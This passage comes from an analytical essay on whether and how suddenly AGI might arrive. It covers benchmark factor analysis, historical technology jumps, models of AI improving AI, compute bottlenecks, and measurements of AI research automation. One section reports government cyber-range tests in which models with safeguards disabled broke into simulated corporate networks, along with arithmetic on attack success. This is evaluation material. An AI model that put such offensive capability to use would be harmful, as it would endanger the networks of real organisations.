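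AI research could also speed itself up in this way. One service might propose algorithms, another prepare data and a third test the results, with people deciding what to build. Drexler therefore separates accelerating progress from a machine that redesigns itself, two ideas that Good's argument joins. He also thinks the services approach would be safer, since a system that does one job and stops is less likely to pursue long-term plans.

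One objection is that customers may prefer an agent. Someone who has to choose and connect 20 services will gladly pay for a system that does this for them, and that system starts to resemble the general agent Drexler considered unnecessary. The technology has also developed differently from what his model would suggest. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that models trained simply to predict web text soon overtook the specialised programs that had dominated language tasks. Most leading models are now designed to handle every kind of task.

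Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialised systems to eventually outperform general ones, because a system that concentrates on a few tasks need not use capacity on unrelated ones. That is true if the tasks are unrelated. But if learning to write code also makes a model better at planning an experiment, a general system gains some of its planning ability without using extra capacity.

In Drexler's world, nobody could name the day AGI arrived, because the range of available services would grow until little was missing. Having a lead would mean having better development services than one's rivals. That could still be very valuable, even though there would be no single powerful machine for a government to find.

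### Whether test scores share a common factor

Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They call the common element *g*, for general intelligence. Researchers can look for something similar in AI by comparing many models' scores on many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability.

Epoch AI did this with principal component analysis. The method gives each benchmark a weight, adds up each model's weighted scores and chooses the weights so that the total accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. It then finds a second weighted total, unrelated to the first, that explains as much as possible of what remains. If scores on 20 benchmarks varied equally and were unrelated to each other, each total would explain about 5% of the variation. Epoch AI used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with scores on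 at least eight of them, and estimated missing scores from those of similar models. The first total, or component, explained about half the variation, and its weights were all positive, so models that did well on one benchmark generally did well on the rest.

The second component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and doing office tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the analyst immediately recognised the pattern as "Claude". The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's and the five lowest all OpenAI's, which suggests that the component reflects what Anthropic chose to work on. Epoch AI could not distinguish the remaining components from noise.

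Two explanations fit these figures. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance at tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance at them all. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. The Claude component is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries also suggests a contingent world.

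Part of the correlation also comes from progress over time, since almost any test will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019. Height and vocabulary are similarly correlated among children aged four to sixteen, because both increase with age, but they have little to do with each other among twelve-year-olds. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on different benchmarks, and warned that benchmarks covering many years of models will tend to agree more.

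Models released at about the same time are therefore more informative. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, grouped models into four release periods and measured the common factor in each, using the same four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The common factor explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% after September 2024, when models appeared that reason at length before answering. The drop would fit growing specialisation, but the last period contains only four models, too few to establish a change, and Krakauer calls the results provisional.

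### Why a common factor does not make a threshold

Even if one factor explained all the variation in test scores, AGI could still arrive gradually. Height is a single quantity, yet nothing special happens when a growing child passes six feet. There is a threshold only if consequences change sharply at some level of ability, and correlations between test scores do not measure consequences.

Abilities can also arrive years apart even when a single scale of general capability fully explains models' scores. Epoch AI fits a separate S-shaped curve to each benchmark, which predicts a model's score from its general capability. Suppose a model at level *x* scores 1/(1 + e^(−(*x* − *d*)/5)) on each of two imaginary tests, where *d* is the level needed to get half the questions right. If *d* is 130 for the first test and 160 for the second, a model at 145 scores 95% on the first and 5% on the second.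 If capability rose by 10 points a year, models would reach 50% on the second test three years after reaching it on the first.

The scale's designers also partly choose its units. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares Epoch AI's index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. A sudden jump on such a scale may come from how its designers spaced the numbers.

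In real data, about half the variation lies outside the first component. This can matter a great deal for work because many jobs need several abilities together, so a model's weakest ability may determine whether it can do the job.

### What AI could and could not do in late 2026

The gap between AI's best and worst abilities is now very wide. The achievements of 2026 include the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and software-checked progress, made with AI's help, on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Yet models released in the same months sometimes miscounted the coffee mugs in a picture.

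The mugs come from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark of 544 questions that are easy for people. The questions form 136 groups of four closely related versions. Google tested 18 models, and the best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on single tries. A model counted as reliable on a group only if it answered all four versions correctly four times each. The same five models were reliable on an average of 86% of the groups.

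Some of this drop is expected because even a small error rate compounds over a run of answers. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 70% of the time. It actually got 16 in a row right 92% of the time because it kept failing the same few questions, and such predictable failures are easier to work around. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

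Errors in visual perception, mostly in judging position or direction and in counting, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. In the trials that Kelly and colleagues ran while choosing questions, people did worst on mathematics and symbol manipulation and best on vision, while models did the opposite. Longer reasoning hardly improved the models' performance on visual questions. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its reliability fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic questions but only 3 on visual ones.

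These results fit LeCun's prediction about perception, but successive versions of the same models have improved quickly:

| Model | Correct on single tries | Reliable on all questions | Reliable on visual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 73.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 30.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |

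GPT-6.2 Astra came out within three months of GPT-6 Astra and failed less than half as often on the visual groups. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models have reached a dead end in perception, though counting mugs in a photograph is still very different from what a cat does when it jumps onto a shelf.

The benchmark also makes models look worse than they are, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. The people who tried the original version of each question got 91% right, a lower score than the best models got on single tries, and nobody asked them to answer the same question 16 times. So *Humanity's First Exam* is good evidence that AI's abilities are uneven, but it does not show that the best models are less reliable than people.

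Learning from experience looks like a deeper weakness. To test it, Epoch AI had models repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, a complex board game. A person would improve after a few games, but *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reports little evidence that the models did. Stronger models have come out since, so the result may be out of date, but it supports Patel's view that a lack of basic learning ability keeps AI from taking over whole jobs. A worker who had to reread the same instructions every morning could still be very useful, but could not get better at the job with experience.

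The same newsletter describes MirrorCode, a test in which AI works alone for weeks to rebuild existing programs, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. The best model scored 56%, which would have been astonishing a few years ago. The test is closer to a complete remote job than exam questions are, but the AI is copying an existing program, so it doesn't have to find out what a customer wants.

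Given this evidence, AGI is probably possible. Systems that learn from data can already do some of the hardest intellectual work, and one of their best-known weaknesses is shrinking within months. It is still unclear whether present methods are enough, and how well models learn from experience will be better evidence than another famous proof.

### The claim that AGI is already here

Some researchers think AGI already exists, which would settle whether it is achievable. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), four academics at the University of California San Diego, argue that "insofar as individual humans have general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do, too". They start from the common idea that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They point out that no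 individual can do everything and that people attribute intelligence to one another on much weaker evidence than language models now provide.

Chen and colleagues think most objections hold machines to a higher standard than people. Language models make things up, but people also have false memories. Models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. Models need far more examples to learn than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took one.

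Philosophers who commented on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, were mostly unconvinced. Daniel Story pointed out that the *Nature* comment defines general intelligence by what people can do, but then dismisses the demand for bodily skills as a bias in favour of people. Tim Maudlin objected to judging intelligence by behaviour alone. He argued that a large enough table of stored answers could reply to any typed question, and nobody would call the table intelligent.

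Maudlin's objection matters little for strategy, because a system that only looks up stored answers could still defeat an army. The chess comparison matters more. How long two masters took to learn makes no difference to the game they play tomorrow, but it matters a great deal if the rules change, as they do all the time in jobs, markets and wars. A system that must be retrained for every change depends on the people who train it, while one that learns as it goes does not. Chen and colleagues may well be right that today's models deserve to be called generally intelligent, but models can meet that standard and still lack the ability to learn as they go, which would let them replace most workers.

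Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, explains that sensible people can disagree so much about whether AGI has arrived because AI's abilities are jagged, meaning that AI is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. A system can therefore satisfy one definition of AGI years before it satisfies another. If AI had progressed smoothly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, it would have met all the usual definitions at roughly the same time, and the differences between the definitions would not have mattered. Toner compares AGI to a cloud, which looks like a single object from far away but has no clear edge once you are inside it. In April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, serious people announced that AGI had arrived, while others said it was at least a decade away.

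She recommends that anyone who expects a sharp change should name the milestone that would cause it and explain why. AI that fully automates AI research could start an intelligence explosion. AI that adapts as well as people do could cause massive and permanent job losses, and self-sufficient AI, Cotra's milestone, could operate without people. Togelius similarly argues that the word AGI leads people to divide time into before and after, and that those who believe in such a division should argue for it openly.

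### Several thresholds instead of one

If different abilities arrive years apart, planners face several thresholds. Suppose, for illustration, that AI matches experts at breaking into computers in year 1, at AI research in year 4, at learning unfamiliar office jobs in year 8, and at running and repairing its own power plants and factories in year 15. AGI, meaning AI that can do most human cognitive work, arrives around year 8. If a government waits until then to act, its networks will have gone seven years without defenses against expert-level AI hacking. If the hacking instead convinces it that AGI has arrived in year 1, it will prepare for mass unemployment seven years too early and may have lost the public's trust by the time the unemployment comes.

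Each threshold also concerns different people. A bank needs to know about the first, and a labour ministry about the third.

This argument is weakest if one ability makes the others arrive sooner. Suppose that automating AI research in year 4 makes all later progress four times as fast. The office-work threshold then arrives in year 5 instead of year 8, and self-sufficiency arrives before the end of year 7 instead of in year 15. Thresholds that were spread over 14 years now fall within six years, and three of them fall within three years. If progress were fast enough, they would be almost indistinguishable from the single event that the word AGI suggests, even though the underlying abilities have little in common.

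## Whether AGI would arrive suddenly

The time between the thresholds would depend on how much AI speeds up its own development. People who predict a sudden arrival can mean different things. They may mean a jump in capability, or a smooth rise too fast for governments and firms to keep up with. They may also mean a jump in consequences alone, which happens when a modest improvement lets a system meet a requirement that earlier systems did not.

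### How often technology has jumped

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looks for jumps in the history of technology. The group measured each jump as the number of years the advance would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, minus the years that had passed since the last record. It called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if the new point lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend.

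AI Impacts examined 38 trends, from ship size and bridge length to explosives and chess programs. Twelve of them, or 32%, contained at least one large, robust jump, and ten events accounted for all of these jumps. But AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so 32% is closer to an upper limit than to an average. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate check of 50 technologies, found big jumps in 12. Its author guessed that about a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would be four in 50, or 8%, and suspected that even this was too high.

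Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of sudden progress. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from half to twice as powerful as TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) suggests four possible reasons. The bomb used a new source of energy. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. By the time scientists realised that a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort to build one. And a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, below which there is no explosion.

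AI differs from the bomb on at least two of these points, because companies have known for years that AGI might be valuable and have kept increasing their spending. But AI that improves AI is a counterpart to a critical mass, as the equations below show. The nuclear jump looks smaller when measured in explosive power per dollar, which is closer to what armies care about. AI Impacts found no clear jump by that measure, though its evidence on cost was weak.

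In several other cases, the jump began a faster trend. A superconductor discovered in 1987 worked at a temperature that the old trend would have taken another 140 years to reach, and from then on the record rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. AI's history is smoother. Between 1984 and 2018, the ratings of the best chess programs never jumped by as much as ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Image recognition didn't make a jump that large in 2012 either, when the neural network AlexNet transformed the field, although there were only two years of earlier competition results for comparison.

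The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but until 1919 none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the ocean. The first to do so was about four times as fast as the quickest passenger liner, because the transatlantic speed record gained 16 years of improvements at once. The same thing happened in 1957, when intercontinental missiles cut the time needed to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace points out that someone watching the trends could have predicted this, because a missile has to travel at a certain speed to reach that far. So even a very sudden change in consequences may be predictable if forecasters know what requirement must be met and measure progress towards it.

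### Arguments that AGI would be an exception

Sudden jumps in technological progress are rare, but AGI might be an exception. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews eleven arguments for a jump and finds none of them convincing, though it treats the question as open. One of these arguments is the comparison with chimpanzees that Christiano tried to answer.

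Another argument for sudden arrival is that intelligence may rest on a single simple idea, so whoever finds it would make enormous progress in one step. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps in progress are rare. Developers may also already have the idea and need only more computing power to exploit it. Progress would then depend on how quickly they can add chips, and they usually add them gradually.

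A company that has trained one AGI could soon run a vast number of copies, but copying only makes an existing jump bigger. All software can be copied this easily. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers in a week, and little changes because each copy replaces a slightly worse player. Copying an AGI would likewise not create a jump if the previous AI model could do almost the same work.

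AI Impacts also argues that a threshold in value need not cause much of a jump in value for money. Suppose a gun that fires at 500 metres per second is a hundred times as useful as a slightly slower one. Manufacturers will then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to make it, so buyers get a much better gun at a much higher price. This holds only if manufacturers foresee the threshold and the first product to cross it is expensive. Both conditions can fail for general-purpose AI, because a developer may train a model for ordinary coding and find that it has crossed a threshold in hacking at no extra cost.

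The argument that uneven skills would make AGI arrive suddenly has become stronger since AI Impacts reviewed it. To replace a person, a machine has to be adequate at every part of the job, and by then it will be far better than people at some parts. AI Impacts answers that people can use the machine for those parts earlier. Drivers, for example, relied on computers for navigation long before computers could drive. But it concedes that speed is an exception, since a human driver cannot use the instant reactions of a computer that steers badly. AI research now has this problem. Clark reports in *Import AI 458* that staff at Anthropic, which he co-founded, increasingly check and direct the work of AI agents, and that people often slow the agents down. If AI could do the checking as well, much of the agents' speed might become available at once.

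AI Impacts responded to the intelligence explosion argument by saying that feedback loops are common but very rarely grow fast enough to dominate the world. It added that quantitative models showing very fast growth would strengthen the argument, and researchers have since built such models.

### The mathematics of AI improving AI

Let *A* be software efficiency, meaning how much useful AI work a developer gets from a fixed stock of chips, and let *R* be research effort. A standard model of research says that

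(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* = *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

The left-hand side is the proportional growth rate of *A*. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers get in one another's way, so that doubling their number less than doubles progress. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better.

While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does it, doubling software efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers the same chips can run, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β), so it increases over time if λ is greater than β, that is, if *r* = λ/β is greater than 1.

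Take λ = 0.75. If β = 0.5, *r* is 1.5, and each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(−0.25), or 0.84, of the time of the one before. If β = 1, *r* is 0.75 and each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last. Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient, and the time they take depends heavily on the length of the first one:

| First doubling takes | Ten doublings if *r* = 1.5 | Ten doublings if *r* = 1 | Ten doublings if *r* = 0.75 |
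|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 5.2 years | 10 years | 24.6 years |
| 1 month | 5.2 months | 10 months | 24.6 months |

The value of *r* determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but not how fast it starts. An intelligence explosion that begins with a one-year doubling takes more than five years to reach the thousandfold mark. Progress that begins with a one-month doubling gets there in about two years, even though it slows throughout. Most governments would find the second case more sudden, although it is not an intelligence explosion.

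With *r* = 1.5, the formula also implies that infinitely many doublings would take only 6.3 times as long as the first. This is physically impossible, so *r* must eventually fall as software approaches the limits of what a given set of chips can do. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, see no reason why those limits should lie just above human level. They also note that people could keep *r* near 1 by reacting to progress. During the COVID pandemic, governments tightened restrictions when infections rose and relaxed them when infections fell, which kept the number of people each patient infected close to one in many countries.

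### Estimates of r

Nobody has to wait for AI to take over research before estimating *r*. It equals the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, so researchers can look for it in the record of human work. Eth and Davidson collected these central estimates, most of them from Epoch AI:

| Field | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
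| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The figure for image recognition is the most relevant to today's AI, but its plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4. The figure for algorithms in general is much rougher. Algorithms for large problems typically improved by 28% a year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which gives a ratio of about 4. Eth and Davidson adjust the estimates upwards, by perhaps a factor of two for improvements that developers make after the main training and another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency figures don't measure. Their best guess is that *r* lies between 1 and 4, with high uncertainty.

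Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, for Epoch AI, also find central estimates above 1 when they measure research effort in papers, but they distrust the data. Papers on language omit some of the research that improved language models. For example, the transformer, the design behind those models, uses a technique inspired by work on computer vision. Counting only the staff and chips of AI companies leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise the estimate of *r*.

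They also have doubts about the equation. Economists developed it for whole economies, in which the number of researchers and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply research effort many times over within a few years. The equation implies that an unlimited number of researchers would make unlimited progress at once, but real researchers would still have to wait for their experiments to finish. It also treats better AI as if it were more researchers, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one much cleverer researcher is equivalent to.

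### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

While software improved, companies also bought far more chips and used them for experiments. Some of the progress credited to researchers may therefore have depended on those chips. If AI multiplied the number of researchers but not the number of chips, software could improve more slowly than expected.

Ho and Whitfill estimate the size of this effect from OpenAI's growth after November 2022. They put annual growth at 3-fold for software efficiency, 3.7-fold for the company's computing power and 2.3-fold for its staff. As continuous growth rates, these are 1.1, 1.3 and 0.85. They give computing about two-thirds of the weight because it accounts for roughly that share of research spending. Research inputs therefore grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15, and dividing 1.1 by this gives an *r* of about 0.96. If only labour grows, *r* is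 multiplied by labour's one-third weight, and its effective value falls to about 0.32.

The same correction puts all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates below 1. It lowers Eth and Davidson's range from 1 to 4 down to 0.33 to 1.33, so an intelligence explosion without extra chips would remain possible only near the top of their range.

Chips might also be harder to replace than this calculation assumes. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula in which unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers, working with today's chips, would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. The ceiling depends on a parameter ρ, which is negative when researchers cannot fully replace chips. If labour and chips start with equal weight, the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ), which is 2 for ρ = −1, 32 for ρ = −0.2 and about 1,000 for ρ = −0.1. No one has a good estimate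 of ρ for AI research, so the formula can support almost any conclusion.

Even if bottlenecks capped progress at 30 times today's pace, AGI could still arrive very suddenly, because a decade's worth of progress would take only four months. The bottleneck argument is a stronger case against endless acceleration than against one enormous burst.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given size. The ratio of researchers to chips has also changed by orders of magnitude over the history of AI, and neither has yet become a hard limit, which suggests that each can partly replace the other. This argument is weaker if discoveries require experiments close to the size of the largest current models. As those models grow, a company can run fewer such experiments,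 even if small experiments need much less compute.

Training time raises a similar problem, because each new generation can take months to train. Developers could use efficiency gains to shorten training, but those gains would then not be available for training larger models. For example, two doublings of efficiency would cut a four-month run to one month, but the run would produce the same model, not a better one.

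The case for a large acceleration is therefore stronger than the case for one that sustains itself without more chips. AI companies reported faster progress in 2026, but their computing power was also growing, so we can't determine the value of *r* from these reports.

### Whether the trends have broken

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much AI can do by itself. METR gives models software tasks, records how long each task takes a skilled person, and fits a curve relating the models' success rate to that length. The headline figure is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that METR also uses the curve to find the length at 80% success, which is always much shorter and more useful for deciding what work to hand over without review.

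The headline figure for task length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but it now doubles faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, from June 2026, puts the doubling time at roughly four months. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, cites results that imply 4.2 months since late 2024. Task length grows 3.3 times a year if it doubles every seven months, and 8 times a year if it doubles every four. Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. Starting from there, models would handle tasks of under two hours by December 2026 at the slower pace, and about 20 hours at the faster one.

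Hacking ability has followed a similar course. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised this to 4.7 months, and by May newer models had exceeded its earlier projections.

These figures show a steeper trend but no jump of the kind AI Impacts looked for. Two years of doubling every four months is six doublings, which would have taken three and a half years at the old pace. That puts AI a year and a half ahead of the old trend, far less than the ten years AI Impacts required for even a moderate jump. But ten years is a poor standard for a field that moves this quickly. At the current pace, a model only two years ahead of schedule could handle tasks 64 times as long as expected.

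The measurements are also least certain for the longest tasks, which matter most. METR's January 2026 update increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but only from 14 to 31. Once models can do nearly all of these, it will be hard to tell from the tests how much more they can do. METR chose software because success is easy to check, so the trend may not hold for work where people disagree about what counts as success.

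Clark says that AI progress is accelerating overall, and he expects AI systems to be able to design their own successors by December 2028. Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 40 benchmarks, has no natural unit, so a steepening line on it is weaker evidence of acceleration than a shortening doubling time.

Some developers have begun to publish a more basic measurement called pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compares the loss curves for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and loss falls over time in both. Pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Useful ability could therefore jump even if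 the loss curve is perfectly smooth.

Growth in a total can also accelerate when growth in each of its parts does not. Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Yet OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Suppose one firm earns 90 and triples its revenue each year, while another earns 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, only because the faster-growing firm accounts for a rising share of it. A combined measure of AI ability could accelerate in the same way if developers shifted their effort towards the skills that improve fastest.

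### How much AI research AI already does

Better evidence of an approaching intelligence explosion would come from inside AI companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. The estimate depends on Anthropic's own definition of "led" and on ratings by its own models, which were judging work done by similar models. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check such measurements.

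An increase in the automated share of research from 1% to 26% in six months could have only a small effect on the pace of research, even though it looks like a break in trend. If AI did its share of the work instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, research with 26% automated would go at most 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. The limit is 2 at 50%, 4 at 75% and 20 at 95%, and it disappears when people have nothing left to do. A company whose automated share rose steadily would therefore see modest gains for a long time and then very large ones near the end. This is probably the best reason to expect gradual automation to produce a sudden acceleration, though it assumes that the last tasks are no harder to automate than the first and that the company wants to automate them.

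METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, a larger effect than the 26% figure would allow. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks. The researchers studied about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed staff. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

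If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR estimated, the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI therefore made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This agrees with Anthropic's risk report from August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe AI had doubled the pace yet. A factor of 1.7 is above the limit of 1.35 for the work Claude led, so much of the benefit probably came from Claude's help with work that people led.

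Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted key evidence to avoid speeding up its competitors. METR saw that evidence and was still very unsure, since much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Surveys of staff are weaker evidence still. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its survey about the use of AI provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR also objected that the report left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it. Tests of particular skills are more useful. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% the following April.

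### From steady improvement to sudden success

The sharpest change of 2026 came in AISI's tests of hacking ability. The institute builds simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges, and tests whether a model can break into them and carry out a complete attack. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a small and weakly defended network. A newer version later completed it in six of ten attempts, and completed a second network, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

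AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run without human help. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A setup error also made Zero Energy easier by giving the models more access at the start than AISI intended. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access, the error does not explain why only its successors succeeded.

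A change from never to always looks like a jump in capability, but other tests show that GPT-6 Astra made large improvements on skills its predecessor already had. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a company that tests the security of AI models, compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Finding new flaws in real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Finding new flaws in real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
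| Finding new flaws in real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Finding new flaws in real systems, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Complete attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |

In a long attack, gains of this size can produce a much larger rise in the chance of success. Suppose an attacker can take over a network only by completing 20 steps in order, with up to five tries at each. A model that succeeds on 27% of its tries has a 79% chance of completing any one step, but only a 1% chance of completing all 20. If it succeeds on 59% of its tries, those chances rise to 98.8% and 79%. Slightly more than doubling the success rate per try therefore raises the chance of taking over the network about 80-fold. The two rates per try come from Irregular's attack scenarios, but the network is invented and much simpler than Zero Energy.

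This resembles transatlantic flight, where planes got faster for years before they had the range to cross the ocean. It also shows the weakness of AI Impacts' argument about the expensive gun, because the first models past this threshold were not expensive to use. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for an attack on Zero Energy was $168.

Whether such a jump would have sudden effects in the outside world depends on how much its networks differ in security. If some are far harder to break into than others, each new model will put a few more at risk, and the damage will grow gradually. If thousands of organisations rely on the same software with similar protection, one model may be able to break into nearly all of them. Active defenders also matter because they can shut out an attacker who needs several tries at every step.

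### Observations that would separate the possibilities

The clearest sign of a software intelligence explosion would be software efficiency doubling faster each time while the stock of chips stayed the same. If the first doubling took 12 months, the next two would take about 10 and 8.5 months with *r* = 1.5, but about 14 and 17 months with *r* = 0.75. The first two doublings could easily mislead, because a single good idea can shift either date by a few months. If progress sped up only when companies added chips, that would support the bottleneck argument.

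Experiments could provide an answer sooner. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing what they discover. If those with a tenth as much find nearly as many improvements, computing power is a weak bottleneck. They also propose testing how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, AI researchers could make progress without many expensive experiments. But only a few companies can afford to run this second test at the scale of the largest models.

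To detect a jump in capability, forecasters need to publish predictions before a model comes out and then compare them with its scores on tests that give partial credit. After a real jump, the model would score far above the predictions on many unrelated tests. If it did so only on pass-or-fail tests, it would more likely have improved gradually and crossed the threshold for passing.

How much warning a government gets of sudden consequences depends on what testers record when models fail. If they record that each generation of models gets three steps further into a 20-step attack, the government can estimate when a model will complete it and repair its networks before then. If they report only that every model failed, the government gets no such warning, even if the latest model stopped one step short.

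## Whether a lead in AGI would become a decisive advantage

A sudden jump in ability puts one company or country ahead only until its rivals make the same jump. For the lead to become decisive, the leader would have to gain so much wealth or force in that time that catching up in AI would no longer help its rivals. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for RAND, models the economic half of this problem. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a self-reinforcing lead that grows until the follower can't realistically restore the balance in time to matter.

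### How a lead could feed on itself

Sytsma imagines two blocs of countries, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them: technology (how good their AI is), deployment (how much work AI does in their economies) and hardware (how much computing capacity they have to run it). Better AI is worth using in more places, wider use gives developers experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Meanwhile, the follower copies, invests and catches up.

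He measures each gap as the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means the two blocs are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 1.39 means it has four times as much, so doubling a gap squares the ratio. Once the leader's initial head start is over, and if hardware is plentiful, two equations describe the technology gap *x* and the deployment gap *z*:

d*x*/d*t* = λx × *x* + β × *z*

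d*z*/d*t* = ρ × *x* + λz × *z*

β is how strongly wider use improves the AI, and ρ is how strongly better AI widens its use. λx and λz are single numbers that describe what each gap would do by itself. They are negative if followers catch up. With λx at −0.14, for example, a technology gap would halve in about five years. λx is positive if having better AI helps the leader build still better AI, which is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion.

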